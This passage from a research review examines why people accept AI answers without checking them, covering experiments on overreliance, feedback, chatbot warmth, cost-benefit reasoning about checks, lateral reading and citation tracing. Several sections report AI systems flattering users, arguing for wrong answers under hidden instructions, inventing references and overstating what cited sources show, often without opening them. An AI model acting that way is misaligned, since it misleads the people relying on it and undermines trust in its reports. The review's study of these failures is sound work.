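| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **Automatic advice, reminders of the stakes** | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
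| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The fall in correct answers is at least as worrying as the fall in "I don't know". Without money at stake, correct answers dropped from 27.5% to 9.2% across the three experiments, so the AI did more than lead people to replace an honest "I don't know" with a wrong guess. On average, it also turned about 18 in every 100 answers from right to wrong. Strict marking doesn't explain these errors, since the researchers would have accepted "a car" for Monica's Toyota.

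Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in their first experiment involving money. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

Money restored some of people's caution about the AI. They asked for its advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the experiment with reminders) and answered more questions correctly. Money had much less effect on how often they said "I don't know". It had no reliable effect in the first experiment with money. In the experiment with reminders, it raised the rate among people with AI by about six percentage points, but their rate never exceeded 8%.

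Money had a similar, modest effect on people's willingness to decline whether or not AI was available. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that AI would weaken this effect.

In the experiment with optional advice and reminders, participants who had AI and money at stake got 16% of questions right and about 76% wrong, losing an average of 36 cents over six questions. They would have lost nothing by declining all six. The equivalent group without AI lost an average of about 3 cents.

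Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people need less certainty to commit to an answer when a fluent one is available. They also say that people may trust the AI or see less downside to committing, and their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The accuracy figures don't describe people using the best current chatbots. When the researchers tried leading models in July 2026, all of them failed on Monica's vehicle but were often right about the other films.

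### Students with an ordinary chatbot

An earlier field study with genuine AI errors had more mixed results. For *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), Zheng, Hao and colleagues gave university students half an hour with ChatGPT-4 in autumn 2023, during their regular study sessions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. ChatGPT replaced the fellow students who normally helped them. The researchers analysed 315 conversations, each about one quiz problem, from 182 students.

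They sorted the conversations by whether ChatGPT's advice was correct, whether it addressed the question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. The following counts combine their twelve categories.

| ChatGPT's advice | Student followed it | Student did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct and relevant (212)** | 131 | 81 |
| **Correct but irrelevant (47)** | 2 | 45 |
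| **Wrong (56)** | 30 | 26 |

(A note below the researchers' own table gives 46 cases for a category in which the table lists one. Only the table's figure fits the total of 315.)

Students rejected 81 of the 212 correct and relevant answers, an underreliance rate of 38%, which is far higher than in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. In 46 of those 81 cases the student got the problem wrong, while only 13 students got a problem wrong by following wrong advice. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not over-rely on AI.

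The counts don't support that conclusion. Wrong advice led to few wrong answers partly because ChatGPT gave wrong advice in only 56 conversations. Students followed it in 30 of them, an overreliance rate of 54%. They followed correct and relevant advice only slightly more often, 62% of the time (a d′ of about 0.2). With so few cases of wrong advice, the eight-point difference could easily be chance.

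The irrelevant replies belong in a separate row because students had little reason to follow them. For example, one student asked ChatGPT whether "this" could be solved with a particular rule of calculus but didn't include the problem, and ChatGPT replied that it needed to see it.

In 66 of the 131 cases where students followed correct and relevant advice, their final answer was still wrong. In one physics example, ChatGPT gave two students the right formula for entropy, which divides heat by temperature. One student divided by 293 and got the right answer, while the other divided by 20, apparently because they hadn't converted the temperature from degrees Celsius to kelvins.

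The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Another AI model, GPT-4o, labelled whether the advice was correct and whether the student had followed it, and it agreed with human experts on just over 85% of a small set of test cases. Of the 30 students who followed advice labelled wrong, 17 still got the right answer. One possible reason is that the model labelled any self-contradictory advice as wrong, so a student could have followed the correct part.

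The students were new to ChatGPT and accustomed to getting help from people they trusted, which may explain why they ignored so much good advice. Students today use AI far more, so they may well ignore good advice less often. It is less clear that they have become better at spotting errors.

Younger pupils can have trouble recognising an inadequate answer even if it isn't false. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 six science problems each. The pupils could ask ChatGPT, which then ran the older GPT-3.5 model, as many questions as they liked. They rated how useful each reply was, and experts rated the depth of the same replies. The pupils failed to detect vague explanations and often asked no follow-up questions. The final explanations they wrote in their own words were only moderately good.

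Each problem came with a suggested opening question, and the researchers had deliberately made some of the questions vague. Pupils used the suggestion 85% of the time when they judged it to be good and 76% of the time when they judged it to be poor, even though they had to type it in from a sheet of paper. Recognising that a question was poor evidently didn't stop most of them from using it, although doing so had little downside and some may have been curious about the reply.

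Abdelghani and colleagues describe this pattern as over-reliance. But they assessed whether replies were useful and deep, so the study doesn't show how often pupils accepted false information. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, and the pupils might have been just as satisfied with a vague paragraph in a textbook.

### Does a rigged AI give a fair test?

The main objection to the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues is that they made the AI fail far more often than it normally would. Participants may have learned from experience that chatbots are usually right about short puzzles. If so, it was reasonable for them to follow the chatbot, since they didn't know the researchers had made it less reliable.

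Comparisons of people and AI on hard questions support this objection. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The model got 68.9% right, while individual participants averaged 43.5%. A participant who accepted every answer from the model would have had an overreliance of 100% but scored about 25 percentage points higher than the average participant working alone.

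Xu and colleagues also tested how people respond to an AI's genuine errors. For the questions on which the model was least confident, they showed participants its two most likely answers with explanations. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Unlike in the rigged experiments, wrong suggestions did not make people do worse than they had alone. But seeing two candidate answers may have warned people that the AI was unsure, and their accuracy was so low to begin with that it had little room to fall.

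Shaw and Nave, the researchers who rigged their AI, have replied to some of this. In Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw describes the experiments as a clear demonstration of cognitive surrender, not a full account of how people use AI. Shaw also says that surrendering to an AI can improve accuracy, and that the important thing is knowing when it helps. Nave told The Capitol Forum that it makes sense to surrender when the AI is right.

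Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they needed an unreliable AI. Following good advice is sensible, so it doesn't show whether people have stopped judging for themselves. They say that because their AI was usually wrong, sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know". This claim is too strong, since nobody had told the participants that the AI was unreliable. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same extent when the advice is usually correct.

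The objection is therefore stronger against calling the participants irrational than against the finding that they missed errors. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a little arithmetic would have exposed a wrong answer, but most people who consulted the chatbot still gave that answer. A better AI would make fewer errors, but people might catch a smaller share of them because they would have little reason to doubt a tool that rarely fails. The payment experiment is consistent with this, since people followed wrong answers less often when they had feedback that could reveal them. Testing it properly would require an AI that is right perhaps 95% of the time and enough participants to study its few errors.

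### Reasoning ability and prior knowledge

Shaw and Nave gave participants a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher had about 77% lower odds of following a wrong answer once they had opened the chat. The researchers did not find this link in the time-pressure experiment, but they did find it when they combined all their data. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were also less likely overall to follow wrong answers, while those who said they trusted AI more were much more likely to follow them.

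These are correlations, and the one with intelligence is simple to explain, because someone who can solve the puzzle knows the right answer and can see that the chatbot's is different. That skill may not carry over to questions that depend on facts, such as what Monica drives.

To notice that an answer to a factual question is wrong, people need to know something about the subject. *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024) describes school students using ChatGPT during a laboratory session on the physics of sound. Students who already understood the physics could judge whether its answers were trustworthy, but one group knew almost nothing about waves and could do little to challenge them. This was a small case study, but the difficulty is general, because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

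Prior knowledge doesn't always protect people either. In the film experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to answer with or without AI, so the two groups should have had similar knowledge. The people with AI still gave far fewer correct answers, so some of them must have abandoned an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for the AI's answer.

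## Why do people accept AI answers without checking them?

People may accept AI answers because they never learn which ones were wrong, because the presentation reassures them, out of habit, or because checking doesn't seem worth the effort. Several of these causes can operate at once, and most studies can't separate them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as choosing a car. By its classification, all 18 examined reliance, but only six examined whether people checked an answer and two whether people doubted it.

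### Missing feedback

People often don't find out whether an AI answer they used was right. A teacher may overlook a false date in an essay, and the effects of bad career advice may take years to appear. Someone who never hears about an assistant's errors has little reason to start checking its answers.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's track record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. For example, they had to say whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

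The adviser was usually a language model with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how many participants then switched to the adviser's answer, grouped by how often it had argued for the right answer in the first four conversations.

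| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **2** | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **3** | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| **3** | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| **4, AI adviser** | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| **4, human adviser** | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended on a question the participant had been unsure about. The adviser was right about half the time, so switching answers was often an improvement. A bad record made the adviser less persuasive only when participants received feedback. Even then, 61% switched after learning four times that it had been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure people were.

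The third experiment measured overreliance more directly. It ended with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser was always wrong on this question and every switch was a mistake. The researchers also randomly chose who received feedback. Among participants who received none, 48% of those whose adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those whose adviser had been right every time. This difference could easily be due to chance.

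Feedback made people much less likely to follow the bad adviser, but it seems to have made them more likely to accept the good adviser's wrong answers (67%, compared with 38% without feedback). Participants had learned how reliable the adviser had been so far, but they couldn't tell from that whether its next answer was right.

People resisted some false claims even without feedback. When participants disagreed with the AI in the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet participants who had received only wrong advice were no warier of the AI by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

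In the fourth experiment, some participants got advice from another participant recruited online instead of from the AI. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. Even in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls only when people learn of its errors. The human advisers often didn't know the answers themselves, so the experiment didn't compare the AI with experts.

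The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so the experiments show how people judge advice unaided, not whether they would have checked it. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. Ordinary chatbots also aren't instructed to defend wrong answers, so it may be easier to persuade them to correct one.

### Fluency, warmth and a trusted name

Half of the students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a line stating which answer was correct. On the final question, 17% of them switched to the AI's wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The same false answer was more convincing with an explanation, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from smooth wording and how much from the arguments themselves.

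Flattery may have helped the AI persuade participants. When the AI disagreed with a participant, its odds of winning them over were about 2.5 times higher if its first message flattered them. But Jones and colleagues didn't assign flattery at random, so the AI may have been more likely to flatter people who already sounded receptive.

In an experiment with 199 participants and six factual questions, Yazan and colleagues randomly varied a chatbot's warmth. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep talking. Its answers were rewritten from the neutral chatbot's, so the facts were the same. Participants with the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with it when it was wrong.

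Warmth seems to have made people agree somewhat more in general, whether the answer was right or wrong. The researchers stress that its effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the effect on right answers was almost the same size (1.9 times the odds) and narrowly missed significance. Warmth had no detectable effect on how often people looked elsewhere or how many questions they got right.

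A second experiment found no such advantage for warmth. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve this. An AI assistant then presented counterarguments, and participants decided again. Everyone received the same arguments, but the assistant's tone was either warm or neutral, and some versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

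The neutral assistant without personal analogies changed people's confidence the most. Warmth and personal analogies each weakened the effect, but combining them restored it. With every version of the assistant, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. The scenario had no right answer, so changing their minds wasn't overreliance. Every participant talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, so some might have changed their minds only because they had a second chance to decide.

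The case that warmth makes people accept AI answers is therefore weak, and a plain, confident explanation seems to persuade people well enough without it. Thinking well of an adviser doesn't always change what people do either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to an AI, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the three groups' donation decisions didn't differ.

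An assistant on a hospital's or airline's website may also seem more reliable because an organisation stands behind it. This is plausible but largely untested. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of such assistants and drew most of their evidence from search tools, quizzes and simulated advice. That evidence can't show whether people would check the same answer less carefully if it appeared under a hospital's logo.

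In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation may just make an answer feel complete. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the general warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Organisations may weaken their own warnings by advertising the same tool as reliable.

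### Habit and disposition

Some people check nearly every AI answer, while others check almost none. In the experiment with six factual questions, Yazan and colleagues recorded which web pages participants opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted sources other than AI for all six questions, 54 for only some, and 63 for none. Neither the question nor whether the chatbot was right detectably affected whether people consulted these sources.

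Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. They rated their trust only after the task, so the task may have affected their ratings. The figure of 82 probably overstates how many people check everything in daily life, because the researchers put a web search button under every question and most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they would have to install software that tracked their browsing.

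Regular use might also make accepting AI answers a habit. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated their trust in AI, their use of it and three habits in their coursework: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why things work, and thinking critically.

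Students who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported less reflection, critical thinking and desire to understand. In the statistical model, students whose AI use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on desire to understand. Years of study and experience with AI didn't significantly change these relationships.

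Students who were confident with computers, enjoyed technology or were comfortable with risk were more prone to disengage in this way, because they used AI more. The link looks small for technical confidence. Its direct connection with AI use in the model is between 0.06 and 0.14, and multiplying that by 0.66 gives less than 0.1 for reflection. Choudhuri and colleagues report 0.17, which their other figures don't seem to support.

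The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show that using AI made students think less. Students who already disliked reflecting may have turned to AI more often, or a heavy workload may have led to both. Any of these explanations would produce the same correlations. To tell them apart, researchers could follow students over several terms, or randomly assign some to use AI regularly and compare how their habits changed. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, not causes. They asked only about thinking habits, so a low score doesn't mean that a student accepted wrong answers.

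Other studies give mixed evidence on whether knowledge makes people more careful. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who rated their AI literacy higher followed the assistant more, although they didn't trust it more. In the experiment with six factual questions, people who said they knew more about chatbots were no more likely to check, but they did answer more questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong. Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. People who liked effortful thinking more were harder to persuade, by about four percentage points per standard deviation.

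### When a check is worth the effort

Checking takes time, so skipping it can be sensible. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that handing work to AI may be a rational response to courses that reward efficiency and impose few immediate penalties for shallow work. Some users say they weigh the stakes. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, and about one in ten said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%".

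A simple calculation shows when a check pays. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the check finds the error, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of the check. On average the check saves p × d × L, so it is worth doing when

p × d × L > c

Suppose an analyst uses an AI answer in a report. An error in the answer would create 10 hours of extra work, and a 10-minute check would find it half the time. If 5% of such answers are wrong, checking saves an expected 0.05 × 0.5 × 600 minutes, or 15 minutes, so the analyst should check. If only 2% are wrong, the expected saving is 6 minutes, which is less than the check takes. Checking saves time overall only when more than about 3.3% of answers are wrong. This assumes that finding the error avoids all the extra work and that the check never leads the analyst to reject a right answer.

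As models improve, the probability p that an answer is wrong falls, and fewer answers are worth the effort of checking. By this argument, people who stop checking may be responding correctly to better tools. The argument may also explain some behaviour in experiments, where mistakes have few or no consequences for participants. For example, Shaw and Nave's participants followed fewer wrong answers when they received payment and feedback.

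The argument works best for checks that are slow or unreliable. Searching for the name of a court case might take one minute and expose an invented case 90% of the time. With the same loss of 10 hours, the search saves more time on average than it takes, even if only one citation in 500 is false. A false citation in a court filing can easily cause a greater loss, so the calculation doesn't justify the lawyers' failure to search.

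It also requires people to know how likely the AI is to be wrong, and they usually don't. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, one adviser was always wrong in the first four conversations and another was wrong half the time. Without feedback, participants on average rated the two as making errors equally often. In the experiment with six factual questions, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones. Marcoccia and colleagues found that access to an AI that was nearly always wrong made people more confident.

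A model's test score doesn't give the chance that a user will end up with a wrong answer, which depends partly on what people ask and how they use the reply. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when the researchers tested them alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

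People could estimate the error rate, p, by checking a sample of answers, but this takes many checks when errors are rare. The analyst's check misses half of all errors, so the analyst would need about 180 checks in a row that find no errors to be 95% confident that p is below 3.3%. At 10 minutes each, these checks would take 30 hours, though an organisation could divide them among its staff. Someone who never checks doesn't get this information and may keep accepting answers long after the calculation would favour checking.

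Better models may also make errors that are harder to find. For their six questions, Yazan and colleagues meant to use ones that earlier chatbots had answered badly, but newer models got most of those right, so the researchers wrote new questions that depended on fine details or conflicting sources. For example, bottlenose dolphins were the first non-primates shown to recognise themselves in a mirror, but a later study of elephants became better known, and many web pages wrongly put the elephants first. A quick search could easily seem to confirm a chatbot's wrong answer.

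When errors are harder to spot, the same check finds fewer of them and is less worthwhile. If the analyst's check found only one error in five, it would save an average of 6 minutes at an error rate of 5%, so skipping it would be reasonable. But accepting the answer unchecked would still lose the analyst an average of 30 minutes. The sensible response is to look for a better or quicker check, such as software that prompts people to check particular claims.

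The person who decides whether to check often bears only part of the loss from an error. Suppose an error wastes 10 hours in total, but only two of them are the analyst's. At an error rate of 5%, the check saves an average of 15 minutes in total, of which the analyst gains 3. The analyst can then reasonably skip a check that would be worthwhile overall. In the CPS case, the boy's lawyers had to discover that the prosecutor's citation was false.

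Courts can shift some of the loss from a chatbot's mistake back to the company that uses it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blanchard and colleagues describe, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Rulings like this give airlines a financial reason to check their chatbots' answers.

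## When people do check an AI answer, do they find the error and the source?

Checking helps people find errors in AI answers, but it often fails. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people judge the accuracy of true and false AI answers. Some saw web search results next to each answer, some ran their own searches, and some had neither. The first two groups rated the false answers as less accurate than the third group did. People who ran their own searches also rated the true answers as more accurate, so searching did not simply make them more suspicious of all the answers. These ratings were averages, so some people may still have believed the false answers after searching.

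### From starting a check to acting on it

*Beyond checking* (Wei and Shang, 2026), a review of studies in higher education, separates four things that research on students and AI often treats as a single behaviour: whether someone starts a check, how well they carry it out, whether it succeeds, and what they then do with the answer.

Suppose a chatbot tells a student that a bridge opened in 1932, and the student searches for the bridge to check the date. Opening the city archive makes for a better check than opening a travel blog. The check succeeds if it gives the student good reason to conclude that the date is right or wrong. They then have to keep the date, correct it or leave it out. A careful search can end without an answer because the records conflict, while a glance at the travel blog may happen to give the right date.

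Wei and Shang examined 14 studies in detail. None of them measured both whether a check succeeded and whether people then made the right decision about an answer of known quality. For example, one study recorded which of ChatGPT's suggestions 78 translation students accepted, but no expert had judged the suggestions, so nobody can say which decisions were right. Another gave 98 students both right and wrong claims to use in their writing, but didn't observe whether the students checked them.

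Wei and Shang ran targeted rather than exhaustive searches up to August 2026, so they may have missed a suitable study. Yazan and colleagues' experiment with six factual questions is not among the 14, but it came closer because the researchers both tracked people's checks and scored their decisions.

People sometimes notice an error and accept it anyway. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for half an hour on tasks from their own work. Six pointed out inaccuracies but accepted them without checking further. One noticed that a summary had confused GPT-4 with GPT-4V, a version that can process images, and decided that it didn't matter for the task. That may have been sensible, but a count of detected errors alone would not show that the researcher had accepted the error.

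### Seven students who checked and still failed

The most direct evidence that checking can fail comes from a small study by Zhang and colleagues, which Wei and Shang describe. Fifteen students thought aloud while working on two academic tasks with ChatGPT, whose output contained plausible falsehoods. Seven of them consulted other sources, asked ChatGPT to check itself, or did both, and still failed the first task.

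Seven out of 15 students is a failure rate of 46.7%, but with so few students the 95% confidence interval runs from 24.8% to 69.9%. Even that range applies only to students like these on this task. The students used GPT-3.5 in late 2023, and current chatbots make different errors and search the web much more often. The study shows that people can check an answer and still miss its errors, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

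### What makes a check good

Wei and Shang list four things that make a check better: independent sources, competent sources, coverage of all the claims, and corroboration.

A source is independent if its information didn't come from the same place as the AI's answer. Ten websites that copied one mistaken article count as one source. For example, many web pages repeat the same wrong answer to the question of which animal first recognised itself in a mirror.

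Another AI tool may not be a competent source to check against, as one researcher in a study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues found. Consensus, a search tool for academic papers, had wrongly labelled a paper as a systematic review. The researcher believed the label and, because they didn't want systematic reviews, discarded a paper that might have been useful.

Coverage means checking every claim that matters. Another participant received four quotations from a chatbot and checked only one. The two halves of that quotation came from separate sentences in the same paragraph, so it was strictly a misquotation, but the participant judged it correct and didn't check the other three. Confirming one claim in an answer is little evidence that the others are right. If each of ten claims has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, confirming one still leaves a 37% chance that at least one of the other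 nine is wrong.

Corroboration means that separate sources agree. It is strongest when the sources are also independent and competent, so two original studies are better evidence than a dozen news reports about one of them.

### Why asking the same chatbot again is weak evidence

Asking a model the same question again can reveal that its first answer was a guess. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. But if a model has learned a false claim that is common in its training text, it may well repeat it every time. Wei and Shang likewise note that a second answer may reveal an inconsistency but doesn't come from an independent source.

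Invented figures can illustrate the difference between asking a chatbot again and checking an independent source. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. When asked again, it repeats 95% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Asking again therefore confirms 76 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so about 12% of the confirmed answers are wrong, compared with 20% of the original answers. Now suppose an independent source also agrees with 95% of the right answers but with only 5% of the wrong ones. It confirms 76 right answers and one wrong one, so about 1% of the confirmed answers are wrong.

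Asking a different chatbot probably falls somewhere in between, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

Asking a chatbot for its sources can fail too. One researcher in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues was working on a new topic with little earlier research and asked the chatbot for references three times. It gave made-up references in correct academic format and repeated the same two links, which were only partly relevant.

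### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means leaving a page or an answer to check independent sources about it and whoever is responsible for it. Educators took the method from professional fact-checkers. The usual alternative is to stay on the page and judge it by its design, tone and description of itself, all of which its owner controls.

Suppose a chatbot states that pupils get better grades when school starts at ten o'clock, and cites a page from a "Centre for Sleep and Learning". A lateral reader would:

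1. Open the cited page just long enough to see who published it and what evidence it gives.
2. Search for the centre's name in a new tab, to see what others have written about it and who pays for it. They might discover that it belongs to a mattress company.
3. Search for the claim itself, without the centre's name, and look for the original research.
4. Compare what several unconnected sources have found, then return to the chatbot's answer and decide what to do with it.

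The second step helps the reader decide how much support to look for elsewhere. It doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because a mattress company can publish accurate research.

A web page usually has one publisher to look up, but a chatbot's answer may combine material from a dozen pages with text that comes from none of them. The reader therefore has to check each important claim separately. Search engines also put AI summaries above their results, and a summary may repeat the claim the reader is trying to check, so it shouldn't count as a second source.

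### Tracing a citation

When an AI answer includes a reference, the reader can check whether the work exists, whether the details cited for it are right, whether it contains the claim, and whether it is a sound source for that claim.

For example, suppose a chatbot cites Zhang and colleagues' study by writing, "University students miss 47% of AI errors even when they check (Zhang et al., 2025)."

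A search for the authors and topic shows that the cited work exists. It is a paper called *Navigating the fog*, about how university students deal with plausible falsehoods from chatbots. A search like this would not find an invented reference, like those that lawyers have submitted to courts.

The citation's details are also correct. The first author is Zhang, the year is 2025, and the paper appeared in the proceedings of a computing conference. Some other AI citations give a real title the wrong author, year or page number.

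The cited source does not contain the claim. The 47% is the share of students who failed one task (seven of 15), not a share of errors. It describes one group working with GPT-3.5 in 2023, not university students in general, and Wei and Shang specifically warn against using it as a general failure rate.

Whether a source is sound depends on the claim it is used to support. A small study in which researchers watched students closely is good evidence that checking can leave errors in place. A claim about how often this happens in general would need a study with many more people, tasks and errors.

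The student could correct the sentence to "In a small study from 2023, seven of 15 students failed a task with ChatGPT although they had checked its output". If the chatbot had cited Wei and Shang's review for the figure, the student should still trace it to the study by Zhang and colleagues, because a review can also misreport a study.

The first two questions usually take a minute or two, but the third requires reading. Visani Scozzi and colleagues found that some sources looked relevant from their titles but didn't support what the chatbot had implied. One participant said they wouldn't have known this without checking the paper.

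Finding the right passage can also be hard. Some participants searched a paper for the chatbot's exact words and found nothing, because the chatbot had rephrased the text. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) includes a guide for people who check AI research reports. The guide recommends searching for paraphrases of the key terms and warns that the relevant citation may be in an earlier sentence or in a list at the end.

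### How often cited sources support the claims

AI systems are much better at citing sources that exist than at citing sources that support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web links, then checked whether each link worked and whether the page was on topic and supported the claim. The table shows results for four of the models.

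| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Fewer than half of GPT-5.4's citations supported their claims, but a reader who only clicked the links would have missed this because all of them worked and nearly all led to a relevant page.

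Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the cited page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. A true claim with the wrong link was therefore counted as unsupported, so these figures don't mean that half of the claims were false. The researchers also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to support. Another AI model graded the claims, after the researchers had adjusted it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements.

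The citations got worse when the models could search more. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest the models mix up facts when they have to combine too much material. They tested only these two models, but the result is a reason not to treat a long list of sources as a sign of accuracy.

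Other tests have produced different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one test in which the cited page supported the claim 78% to 94% of the time, depending on the system, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different questions and scoring rules, so no single percentage describes AI citations in general. The paper also reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were invented.

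In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran their own tests. They found fewer invented web addresses, about 1% to 2% of those cited. They then split answers that used web search into separate claims and looked for support for each.

Only 30% to 46% of claims had support from the citation directly after them. Many claims had no citation directly after them, so this is not the share of citations that were accurate. Some claims had support from another citation in the same answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only from pages that the chatbot had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in anything the chatbot had found.

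A reader who opens the nearest link and doesn't find the claim should try the other links, and then search independently, before concluding that the claim is false. Claims without any support deserve more suspicion. On ChatGPT they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the nearest citation supported.

Newer systems still overstate what their sources show. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) compared the main conclusions of AI research reports with all the documents each report cited. In one report, an AI wrote that a type of image-recognition model needs far fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and is less likely to overfit (learn its examples too closely). The cited papers showed these advantages only in particular comparisons. Such models often have as many parameters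 as their rivals or more, and can overfit more when there is little data.

Across seven systems and four sets of questions, at least 22% of the conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence supported. The rate was about 23% to 32% for two GPT-5.6 models with web search and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. An AI model also assigned these scores, and a human reviewer agreed with only 62% of the conclusions it flagged, so the true rates may be lower. The two human reviewers also disagreed fairly often, because how strongly to word a conclusion is partly a matter of judgement.

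The AI systems overstated conclusions partly because they often had not opened the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on the short extracts in search results, which can leave out a study's limitations. When the researchers gave the two models the full documents and told them to match their wording to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet.

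### How rarely people open the sources

Readers seldom open the cited pages either. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. Of the AI summaries above their Google results, 88% cited three or more sources. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of cases, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. They clicked on an ordinary search result 8% of the time when a summary appeared and 15% of the time when none did.

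People can have good reasons not to open a cited source. Many searches are for trivial things, and some people may have checked the answer another way. But readers who don't open a source can't use it to catch errors, and some claims probably reach finished work without either the AI or the user having opened the page cited for them.

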